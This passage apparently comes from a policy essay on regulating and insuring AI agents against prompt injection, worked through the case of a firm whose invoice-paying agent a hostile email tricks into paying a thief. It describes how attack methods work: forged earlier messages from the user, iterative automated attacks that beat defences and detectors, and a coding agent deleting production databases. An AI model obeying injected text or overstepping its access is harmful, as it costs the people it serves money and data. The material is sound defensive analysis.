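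If a high-risk AI system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, it satisfies the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, provided the manufacturer shows the level of protection in its declaration of conformity. Any court rulings on known exploitable vulnerabilities will therefore affect these AI systems too.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in regulated products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association.

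Even then, the furniture maker's agent will probably not be covered. National Law Review's examples of stand-alone high-risk uses are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and paying invoices is not among them. The AI Act classifies a system mainly by the area of life it affects rather than by what it can do. A program that only ranks CVs must meet Articles 9 and 15, while an invoice-paying agent that can spend all of a firm's money does not have to. Supporters of enforced limits therefore have good reason to want a second test, based on an agent's powers.

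### Uses that the law might refuse

Limits do not help much when the dangerous action is the agent's whole purpose. Suppose a water company wants an agent to read emails from its maintenance contractors and open or close valves as they ask. If the law bars the agent from operating valves, it cannot do the job. If an engineer has to confirm every operation, the agent can only suggest operations, which may still be useful. But if the company insists on running the agent unattended, and closing the wrong valve could cut off a hospital's water, supporters of limits would refuse permission even at a very low attack success rate.

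A legislature could base such refusals on whether anyone could undo the agent's worst action in time. A colleague can cancel a false calendar entry, and a bank can sometimes recall a transfer if the customer notices quickly. But if an agent cuts off the water to an operating theatre during surgery, restoring it after the operation is too late to help the patient.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. That would also rule out letting an agent operate a water company's valves, but the company is free to ignore the advice.

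An EU country that wanted to turn this advice into law would have to regulate the use of agents rather than their sale. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, member states cannot add their own cybersecurity requirements for the sale of products the act covers, but they can set stricter requirements for buying or using those products for specific purposes, if these are necessary and proportionate. According to the EU's legislators, member states may also impose extra requirements on the technology used by essential services. A government could therefore probably stop water companies from connecting an email-reading agent to their valves, though it could not keep a compliant agent off the market. Regulating use makes sense for prompt injection, because an agent that is harmless in a design studio can be too dangerous to allow in a pumping station.

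### A permission rule for the furniture maker

A rule for agents that make payments could be short. One version might read:

- An agent that reads text from outsiders may pay only those accounts that a person at the firm has approved.
- That person gives approval on a screen that the agent cannot operate. The screen shows any difference from the details the firm used before.
- The agent's payments may not exceed a daily total without a person's approval. The firm chooses the total, and the seller sets a low one by default.
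- Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, and the agent cannot change them.
- The seller keeps a record of the outside text that the agent had read before each payment.
- A seller that cannot meet these conditions must leave out the payment function.

With this rule in force, the hostile email still gets the model to order a payment of €20,000 to the new account. But the account is not on the approved list, so the payment software holds the payment and the money stays in the bank. The bookkeeper sees that the timber supplier's bank details have apparently changed, and telephones the supplier on the number in the firm's own records.

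Some attacks would get through. The attacker could phone the bookkeeper and talk them into approving the account, as criminals did before there were agents. A dishonest supplier already on the list could hide an instruction in an invoice and collect more than it was owed, up to the daily limit.

The rule also does not protect information. An attacker who cannot get at the money might make the agent send out the firm's customer list, so the legislature would need a second rule. That rule might allow an agent that has read outside text to send the firm's records only to approved addresses.

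### Whether regulators can foresee what agents will do

Critics object that regulators would never finish writing such rules, because people keep finding new uses for agents. For example, a rule about payments would not cover an agent connected to a warehouse robot.

Regulators can avoid much of this problem by writing rules about actions instead of uses. Most of the harm an office agent can do comes from a few kinds of action, such as paying, deleting, sending, and changing access permissions. A new use will often combine these same actions, so the existing rules will still apply.

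Actions that look harmless but can have dangerous results are harder to limit. Suppose an agent has no payment function but can edit a spreadsheet of suppliers' bank details, and another program pays from that spreadsheet every Friday. An attacker who gets the agent to change one account number will receive that supplier's payment on Friday. A rule about payments by agents would not cover this. A broader rule, that no agent may change where money goes without a person's approval, would, but sellers would find it harder to know whether they had complied.

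The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers assess new functions. Addleshaw Goddard notes that an update may count as a substantial modification if it materially alters data flows or adds interfaces that outsiders can reach, in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. The law then treats the product as new, and the manufacturer has to show again that it complies. Connecting an agent to a new source of outside text could easily count as such a modification. The manufacturer would have to examine the change before release, so regulators would not need to predict it.

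Rules can also outlast the reasons for them, as might have happened with a law requiring users to approve every action an agent took in a browser. Supporters can answer that lawmakers should focus on large or irreversible actions and review the rules every few years. A cap on losses would still be useful with a much better model, because customers who trust an agent more will probably give it access to more money.

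### Users who want broad access anyway

People often grant software whatever access it requests because they want it to work. Critics expect that if the law makes agents ask for confirmation, users will approve every request without reading it.

That is a good argument against frequent confirmations, but a weaker one against the rule for the furniture maker, which requires a confirmation mainly when the firm pays a new account. If the firm takes on thirty suppliers a year, the bookkeeper will see about thirty requests, each unusual enough to deserve attention.

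Determined users can still avoid the limits. The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not apply to free, open-source software that its developers do not earn money from. Someone at the furniture maker could install such an agent and give it the firm's banking password, and duties on commercial sellers would not prevent this. Banks could help by issuing separate credentials for agents, valid only for approved accounts. But if an agent logs in with the bookkeeper's password, the bank may not be able to tell it from the bookkeeper.

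Some people may also object on principle to a law that stops them from risking their own money. A legislature could address this objection by letting individuals raise the limits on their personal accounts, while keeping stricter limits for agents that handle other people's money or data. The stricter limits would apply to the furniture maker if its agent could reach money the business held for customers.

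### Whether limits favour large firms

Complying with design rules is hardest for small companies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must assess risks, write technical documentation and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A large developer can spread the cost over millions of customers, while a start-up may have only 500. The Commission also refuses to accept cost as an excuse, so a small company that cannot afford an adequate safeguard may have to drop the function.

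Large companies could also exploit the rules. A company that makes both a browser and an agent might announce that only its own agent is safe enough to use the browser's saved passwords. Regulators could make this harder by specifying what a limit has to achieve and requiring companies to allow the same access to any agent that meets the specification.

Enforced limits are easier for small sellers to meet than other safety rules. Banks have for years offered simple software that restricts payments to a list of approved accounts, whereas training a model against thousands of automated attacks is expensive. Perhaps only the largest developers could meet a legal requirement for a very low attack success rate, but if the law requires limits on payments instead, a start-up can build an acceptably safe agent on a model that attackers fool fairly often.

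The limits may burden small customers more than they burden small sellers. A large company usually has someone available to approve a new account, but the furniture maker has only one bookkeeper, so a new supplier may have to wait for its money until the bookkeeper is back from holiday.

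## The case for managing the risk through insurance

Even the payment rule proposed for the furniture maker would let some attacks through. Supporters of insurance accept this and want firms to share the losses. Every firm would pay a modest annual premium, and the insurer would compensate the few that suffered a theft.

Insurance can cover losses that liability law often leaves with the victim, such as the furniture maker's €20,000. An insurer that covered theft through a hijacked agent would pay without asking whether the developer was careless or the agent defective.

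Premiums can also give firms a reason to take precautions. In the earlier example of a firm with €500,000 in its account, the expected loss was €50,000 a year without a payment limit and €2,000 with one. An insurer that charged each customer its expected loss plus a margin would offer the firm a discount of about €48,000 a year for a limit that costs €20,000 a year to run. A court applying the Hand formula would also favour the limit, but it would rule only after a theft had led to a trial.

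Insurers have their own reasons to act as private regulators in this way. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, an insurer wants to reduce risk so that it can win customers with cheaper premiums, and once it has sold a policy, it saves money by preventing losses. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how customers drive. Insurers can also change their terms quickly because most commercial policies last about a year, whereas most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements take effect about three years after it became law.

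*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. The paper points out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and it calls for similar bodies to set standards for AI agents. It forecasts that insurers could offer large companies billions of dollars of cover for agents by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Trout has a commercial interest in that forecast, as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such cover.

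### Which existing policy would pay

Most businesses already have insurance, but insurers wrote much of it before agents existed. A policy that neither mentions AI nor excludes it provides what the industry calls "silent" cover, and nobody knows how much of that cover would survive a dispute.

The furniture maker would probably try its crime policy first. Such policies commonly cover false payment instructions that a criminal sends to the bank and, as an optional extra, payments that a deceived employee makes. The insurer could reply that the payment instruction came from the firm's own software, using the firm's credentials, and that the thief deceived a program rather than an employee. The claim would have been simpler if the bookkeeper had read the email and made the payment.

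Cyber insurance typically covers data breaches and the cost of responding to an attack, and sometimes stolen funds. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used insurers' public materials to compare 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They note that a claim may depend on whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The furniture maker's attacker, for example, only sent an email and never logged in to anything. Leung and colleagues still expect most such attacks to remain cyber claims in the near term.

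An insurer has a stronger defence when there is no attacker. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes a coding agent that deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent used valid credentials, so a policy written to cover intruders might not apply. Leading cyber insurers now add wording to confirm that a security failure still counts as one when AI causes it. But Salangsang warns that a programme with a $5 million total limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

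Professional liability insurance pays when a client sues over mistakes in the insured firm's work. It would not help the furniture maker, which lost its own money and has no client suing it. An accountancy firm whose agent sent a client's money to a thief would have a better claim, though its insurer might argue that running the agent was not a professional service. Technology companies buy a related policy, but the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re points out that it protects firms that provide technology services rather than firms that use AI.

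General liability insurance covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Suppose a hostile email makes the furniture maker's agent turn off the workshop's heating in January, and water from burst pipes ruins the stock of the shop next door. This insurance would usually cover the neighbour's claim, but insurers in the United States now have standard wording that could remove this cover.

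### The spread of AI exclusions

Much of the American market builds its policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
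- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies on products and completed work.

Insurers quickly started filing these forms with state regulators. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none a year earlier. The records covered 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 were in force.

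These figures do not measure how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion without adding it to any customer's policy. The insurance specialist Erin Kenneally makes this point in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, but also says that many companies have lost protection without knowing it.

Some insurers have sought broader exclusions of their own. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American all asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies. Berkley's proposed wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that only incorporates it. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion but wanted the option for later.

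### What "arising out of" AI means

CG 40 47 excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses", including text and code, according to *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a guide by the law firm Cohen Seglias. The furniture maker's agent fits this definition.

It is harder to decide whether the water damage to the neighbour's stock "arises out of" the agent. The insurer would argue that the pipes would not have frozen if the agent had not turned off the heating. The furniture maker would blame the attacker and the frost, and add that anyone who hacked an ordinary thermostat could have caused the same damage.

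Courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, and policyholders may still be covered when the injury could have happened without AI, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. The insurer may also have to pay for the defence of a lawsuit that combines AI claims with others. But Leung and colleagues warn that a literal reading of "arising out of" could exclude far more than the few threats the form obviously applies to.

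Broader exclusions are harder for policyholders to dispute. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. An insurer could rely on that clause even if an AI agent had only drafted the email that started a dispute. Haynes Boone advises customers to negotiate, which is easier for a large company with a specialist broker than for a furniture maker with a dozen employees.

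*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares these exclusions to those insurers introduced about twenty years ago, after they realised that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had not priced. Insurers then developed separate cyber policies, and they are now developing separate policies for AI.

### Specialist policies for agents

Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, launched a policy in November 2026 that comes close to what the furniture maker needs. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers small and medium-sized American businesses for both their own losses and claims by others. It applies when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, and it explicitly covers "adversarial manipulation", which should include prompt injection. However, the policy is "non-admitted", which means that state guarantee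 funds generally do not protect customers if the insurer fails.

In Britain, Redberry sells liability cover for AI agents and bases each premium on the risk of the deployment (Business Quarter, *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents*, 2026). An agent that only sorts mail should therefore cost less to insure than one that pays bills.

Larger customers have had specialist cover for longer. Leung and colleagues list a policy from Armilla, a specialist backed by the Lloyd's insurance market in London, with limits of up to $25 million, and one from AIUC with limits of up to $50 million. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Munich Re, a reinsurer, has backed AI sellers' performance guarantees for their products since 2018. The reinsurer charges according to how much customers use the product and requires regular reports, so it may notice a growing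 problem before many claims arrive.

Leung and colleagues found that Armilla, AIUC, Munich Re and Testudo all publicly claimed to sell cover broad enough to include indirect prompt injection. They based this on marketing materials, so the contracts may be narrower.

None of the 26 products explicitly covers or excludes what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent has the trifecta when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted text and can send information out. The furniture maker's agent meets all three conditions. Leung and colleagues advise insurers to examine this combination before agreeing to cover an agent, and tell buyers that a policy is no substitute for removing one of the three. The case for insurance therefore depends partly on the enforced limits that supporters of regulation want.

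### When one flaw hits every customer

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in any year, so it expects 10 claims a year. If the firms' risks are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly number varies, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The insurer will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500.

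Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and a single flaw in it affects either all of them or none. Each firm still has a 1 per cent chance of a claim, and the insurer still expects 10 claims a year on average. But it gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The standard deviation is now 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

Insurance is more expensive when firms share a flaw than when their risks are independent. If each claim is for €20,000, the average cost is €200 per firm in both cases. With independent risks, a reserve of €400,000 would pay for 20 claims. With the shared flaw, the insurer needs €20 million available at all times because all 1,000 firms could claim at once. If investors want an extra return of 5 per cent a year on the reserve, this adds €20 to each firm's premium in the first case and €1,000 in the second. Many firms would not buy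 insurance at that price.

Real attacks fall between these extremes, because an email that works against one firm will fail against some others. But even if a flaw that hits every firm accounts for only a tenth of each firm's 1 per cent risk, the standard deviation is about 31.

An insurer cannot easily avoid the problem by insuring different kinds of customers. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so businesses as different as a bakery and a law firm may use the same model to read their email. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

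Some insurers exclude events that affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues similarly advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers until they can cover such losses. If this exclusion were broad, an insurer could refuse the furniture maker's claim for even an isolated theft, because every successful injection exploits a weakness in the model.

A better remedy would be for insurers to limit the damage from each attack. If every insured firm had a €5,000 daily limit on unapproved payments, a flaw that struck all 1,000 firms on the same day would cost the insurer at most €5 million instead of €20 million. The customers would still share the same model, but the insurer would know roughly the most it could lose in a day.

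### What insurers know about losses

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often customers will claim and how much each claim will cost. Leung and colleagues found no specialist AI policy with published figures on how its claims had developed over time.

Insurers have public records of AI incidents and lawsuits, but these contain little about hijacked agents. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright claims dominate the study, and businesses that use AI barely appear in it. Gallagher Re counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Many of these also concerned intellectual property. Anthropic agreed to pay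 $1.5 billion in one copyright case in 2025, which shows how large a dispute over training data can be but does not help an insurer price the risk that a hijacked agent will misdirect an invoice payment.

Lawsuits are an unrepresentative sample of harm. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared opinions from American federal courts with a database of AI incidents. About 26 per cent of the recorded incidents involved the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the court opinions. Small thefts are especially unlikely to reach a federal court, and a firm that pays a false invoice may record it as ordinary fraud without realising an agent was involved.

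Insurers also do not appear to have designed their products around recorded incidents. A companion study by Leung and colleagues examined 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as conditions change, although it caused none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident.

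Better records would help but would soon be out of date. The attack success rate against Anthropic's browser extension fell sharply within nine months, while customers gave agents more to do. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely less on past claims and more on tests of the agents, much as some cyber insurers already hire experts to try to break into a customer's systems.

Insurers can use tests to estimate how often an attack succeeds, and a payment limit to estimate how much each success could cost, but neither shows how many attackers will try. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing an agent's risk from records of its actions, such as what data it read and whether anyone could undo what it did, but does not estimate how often real agents lead to claims. Insurers will probably have to start with low coverage limits and cautious prices, as they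 did with cyber insurance.

### Whether insured firms would take less care

Critics doubt that insurers would regulate agents well, because a firm with insurance has less to lose from an attack. Suppose a firm with €500,000 in its account buys full cover at a flat price. It can then save €20,000 a year by dropping its agent's payment limit, while the insurer's expected loss rises by €48,000.

*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an undated research memo, replies that insurers can counter this by sharing costs with customers, pricing according to risk and supervising customers directly. The memo treats these as equally standard tools, but cost sharing would work less well here. If the firm had to pay the first €10,000 of any loss, it would still have no reason to keep the limit, because the limit reduces the size of thefts but not their number. The firm would pay €10,000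 whether the thief took €20,000 or €500,000. The insurer would have to offer a large enough discount for keeping the limit or refuse cover without it.

The insurer would also have to check that the limit on what the agent can do was still in place. Cyber insurers usually rely on questionnaires, and *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits these with improving security at many companies. But a firm could answer truthfully in January and connect its agent to the bank account in March. If a theft followed, the insurer might refuse to pay because the answers were out of date, and the firm would learn only then that it was not covered.

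Insurers' usual questions about cyber security may also be the wrong ones for AI agents. Kenneally examined 357 AI incidents and found that in 329 of them, about 92 per cent, no standard cyber precaution would have helped. Checking passwords and installing updates do not stop an agent with legitimate access from making a decision it was not authorised to make. Insurers would need to ask what an agent can read, what it can do and who approves its actions.

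Some evidence suggests that insurers are currently too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, who decide which risks to accept, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap is large, although the surveys asked different people different questions.

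Continuous monitoring could close part of this gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to watch every agent a customer runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would have a strong reason to block attacks because it would pay for the ones it missed. But some customers may not want an insurer's software to see their emails and payments, and competitors could win those customers by asking for less access.

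Sceptics also argue that cyber insurance is still immature after two decades, as AI Frontiers, an online publication, reports. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but not to think agents are uninsurable, because insurers can cover a small firm's capped payments long before they can price the failure of a model that thousands of firms use.

### Compulsory cover and public backstops

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Its model is car insurance, which compensates an injured stranger even if the driver has no savings. Many sellers of agents could also be unable to pay for the harm their products cause. One widespread attack could bankrupt a start-up, and compulsory cover would give its customers a better chance of being compensated. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect the product.

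But liability insurance pays only when the insured is legally liable. If the law does not hold the seller responsible for the stolen €20,000, requiring the seller to insure will not repay the furniture maker. Compulsory cover also gives insurers a veto over who may sell or use agents. While many insurers are still adding exclusions, a broad requirement could keep small companies out of the market. A legislature could begin with agents that handle other people's money, and set the required amount of cover low enough for several insurers to offer it.

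Compulsory cover would not solve the problem of correlated losses, because private insurers cannot promise more than they can pay. Supporters of a public backstop want the government to take on losses above a high threshold. Trout and colleagues point to the 11 September 2001 attacks, after which insurers withdrew terrorism cover, construction projects stalled and aircraft stayed on the ground. They warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way.

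A government backstop, in which taxpayers cover the worst losses, gives insurers and developers less reason to prevent those losses. Among six possible arrangements, Leung and colleagues rank it as the most prone to this problem, and they say that insurers would have to keep a substantial share of each loss. They also think it is the least likely to be adopted soon, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. They expect firms to start by arranging a second model provider or forming mutual insurers owned by their members. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, would take longer because nobody has agreed on how to define the disaster.

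Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, makes four proposals:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents.
- The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, would convene a working group on exclusions.
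- The government would introduce a backstop in stages, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under that law, operators of nuclear plants buy private insurance and share larger losses among themselves, up to a cap.
- Licensed independent verifiers would check AI systems.

The database and the working group could start soonest, and both would help small firms. To be useful in pricing, the database would have to record successful attacks, what each agent had permission to do, and how many similar agents ran without incident. The working group could help the furniture maker more simply, with a rule requiring insurers to state on the first page of a policy whether it covers a payment made by a deceived agent.

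## How permanent the vulnerability is and how much risk remains

An insurer that sells one-year policies needs to know how often prompt injection will succeed in the coming year. A legislature whose law may stay in force for twenty years also has to judge whether the weakness will last that long. People who call the problem unsolved may be making any of three claims:

- No complete fix exists today.
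- No complete fix is possible for current models, which process instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.
- No complete fix is possible for any useful agent, whatever model it runs on.

A complete fix here means a guarantee like the one parameterised queries give against SQL injection. A developer could make attacks extremely rare without being able to offer that guarantee.

Even companies that sell agents accept the first claim. The second relies on arguments like David C's about tokens. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, likewise concludes that current models "do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text". But that finding covers only current models, and someone may yet design one that receives instructions through a separate channel. The third claim, which is the hardest to establish, would hold even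 then.

### Which policies depend on which claim

The case for disclosure depends only on the first claim, because sellers have something to warn about as long as no fix exists. A duty of care does not depend on any of the three. If someone invents a complete fix, courts can treat a developer that leaves it out as careless, just as they can with a website developer that doesn't use parameterised queries.

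Strict product liability depends more on the answer. Its supporters hope that sellers who have to pay for the harm from successful attacks will fund research to prevent them. That research could eliminate the vulnerability if the second and third claims are false. If the third is true, the research can only make attacks rarer, and sellers will have a better argument that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that resists every attack.

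The first claim is enough to justify a cap on an agent's payments, since a legislature can raise the cap as models improve. It is also enough for insurers, who can reprice every year. A permanent ban on some uses, such as letting an agent operate a water company's valves in response to emails, requires something close to the third claim. A public backstop would take years to set up and would be hard to justify if the weakness were about to disappear.

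### The argument that no useful agent can be safe

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make the most direct case for the third claim. They reject the usual description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. Suppose someone emails an agent that handles expenses to ask for a travel refund, and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no instruction to disobey anyone. The agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if it is not, but the text is the same in both cases.

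Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what authority it moves. An attacker succeeds by making a false claim about one of these factors that, if true, would make the agent's action proper. A defender can tell the agent to reject every claim that would justify an action in this way, but some of these claims will be true, and the agent will then refuse honest requests.

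An attacker can also manipulate the agent's judgement without lying about who sent a message or what authority they have. An email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Replying quickly would serve the user if the claim is true, but a false claim with the same wording is an attack.

A short theorem in the paper's appendix makes the tradeoff exact. Suppose the furniture maker's agent receives an email saying that the timber supplier has changed banks. Either the supplier or a thief could have written it, and everything the agent can see is the same in both cases, so it pays the new account with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore wrongly pays the thief with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the supplier with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50 per cent or more. An agent that paid such thieves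 only 1 per cent of the time would refuse 99 per cent of the genuine changes that looked the same.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian present their general argument as informal, because mathematics cannot determine which social norms make an action proper. Their theorem applies only when the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, and they accept that it does not prove such a pair exists in every deployment. A trusted source that tells the agent which world it is in removes the problem.

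Their case for permanence therefore also depends on the claim that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of false contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This is convincing for an agent that negotiates, answers letters and deals with strangers all day, because almost any fact might affect what it should do. It is less convincing for paying invoices, where the main fact to check is who owns the account, and the bookkeeper can check that by phoning the supplier.

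The theorem also applies to people. A bookkeeper who sees only the email cannot tell a genuine change from a false one either, but firms still hire bookkeepers and make rules about when to telephone. Refusing a genuine change delays a payment by a day or two, while accepting a false one costs €20,000, so a firm can choose to refuse genuine changes often in order to accept fewer false ones.

So the third claim is probably true of agents that must act alone on facts they cannot check. Those agents would always be at some risk of being deceived, much as people are. This does not mean that models will always obey hidden text that would not fool a competent employee.

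### Tests on an email assistant

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested their argument on an experimental email assistant. They generated 4,200 pairs of realistic work emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to respond. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. They then tested whether two Meta detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could pick out the emails that claimed authority.

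The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad email than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The two detectors had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59.

This shows that detectors trained on familiar attack phrases miss subtler deception, but not that detection is hopeless. The detectors were given only the email, so they could not check whether the user had really given the authority it claimed, which would make the claim harmless. The researchers had also matched the vocabulary of each pair so that single words would not distinguish one from the other. A detector that also has the user's request, like the program that checks actions in Claude in Chrome, might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

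A second experiment tested attacks on the assistant itself, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 150 scenarios, the user had asked only for something like a summary of the inbox, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway. A second copy of the same model wrote the hostile emails, received feedback on each failure and tried again, in three separate runs of up to 15 rounds. The attacker succeeded in at least one run in 96.7 per cent of scenarios, while the original, fixed emails had succeeded in 0.67 per cent. The best emails also succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro, although they had not been written for either model.

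The most successful emails contained a forged earlier message from the user. Ordinary software could have compared such a message with the user's sent mail, but the assistant had no way to check it. The assistant also had instructions to send emails without asking whenever this seemed appropriate, and the attacker could read those instructions. The harm was an unwanted reply, which a model may reasonably consider less serious than a payment. The experiment therefore shows how badly an agent can do when it has to judge claims it cannot verify, but not how often a commercial product of late 2026 would send money to a thief.

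Training against familiar attacks can make an agent's judgement worse. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a version that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model replied to 54 per cent of the emails that falsely claimed authority, and the trained one replied to 88.2 per cent. Yet on a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent any emails. The comparison covers only one training method, but it shows that a model can resist every attack of one kind and still fall for most attacks of another.

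Clearer instructions helped more. In scenarios with no attacker, a colleague asked the assistant to do one thing the user had authorised and to send an outsider an email the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised email in 34 per cent of cases, but in none when the user had stated that outside emails needed approval. The same statement reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65 per cent to 12 per cent.

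### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to beat a particular defence. The strongest evidence that published defences fail against such attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They tested 12 defences from recent research and products, and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. For most of the 12, attackers' success rates were originally reported as near zero. Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model, but most protect against prompt injection.

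Their automated attacks all work as a loop. A program writes some hostile texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the most promising texts to write the next batch. This method is not new, but earlier evaluations had mostly reused a fixed list of attacks that were already known when the defence was designed.

The defences failed in similar ways although they worked on different principles:

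| Kind of defence | Example | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking or repeating trusted text | Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested let through more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent. Many of the attacks that got through looked like ordinary office rules, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate email. The researchers still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they take few resources to run and stop unsophisticated attackers.

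The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively beat every defence, while one of the automated methods succeeded in 69 per cent of cases. Developers who test only with automated attackers may therefore miss attacks that a determined person would find.

These results strongly support the first claim, that no fix exists today, but they are weaker evidence of how much risk remains in a product. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the effort each success took. In some tests the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a thief writing to the furniture maker could not see. The researchers mostly broke the defences one at a time, while commercial agents combine several. The models they tested are also more than a year old.

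The results don't support the second claim either. Nasr and colleagues note that image recognition models did gain meaningful resistance when developers generated new attacks throughout training instead of reusing an old list. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker in much the same way. Even so, no series of tests can establish that a defence is secure; it can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

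### Attack success rates in late 2026

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports results for its own models and some competitors' models on a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Successful attacks would leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

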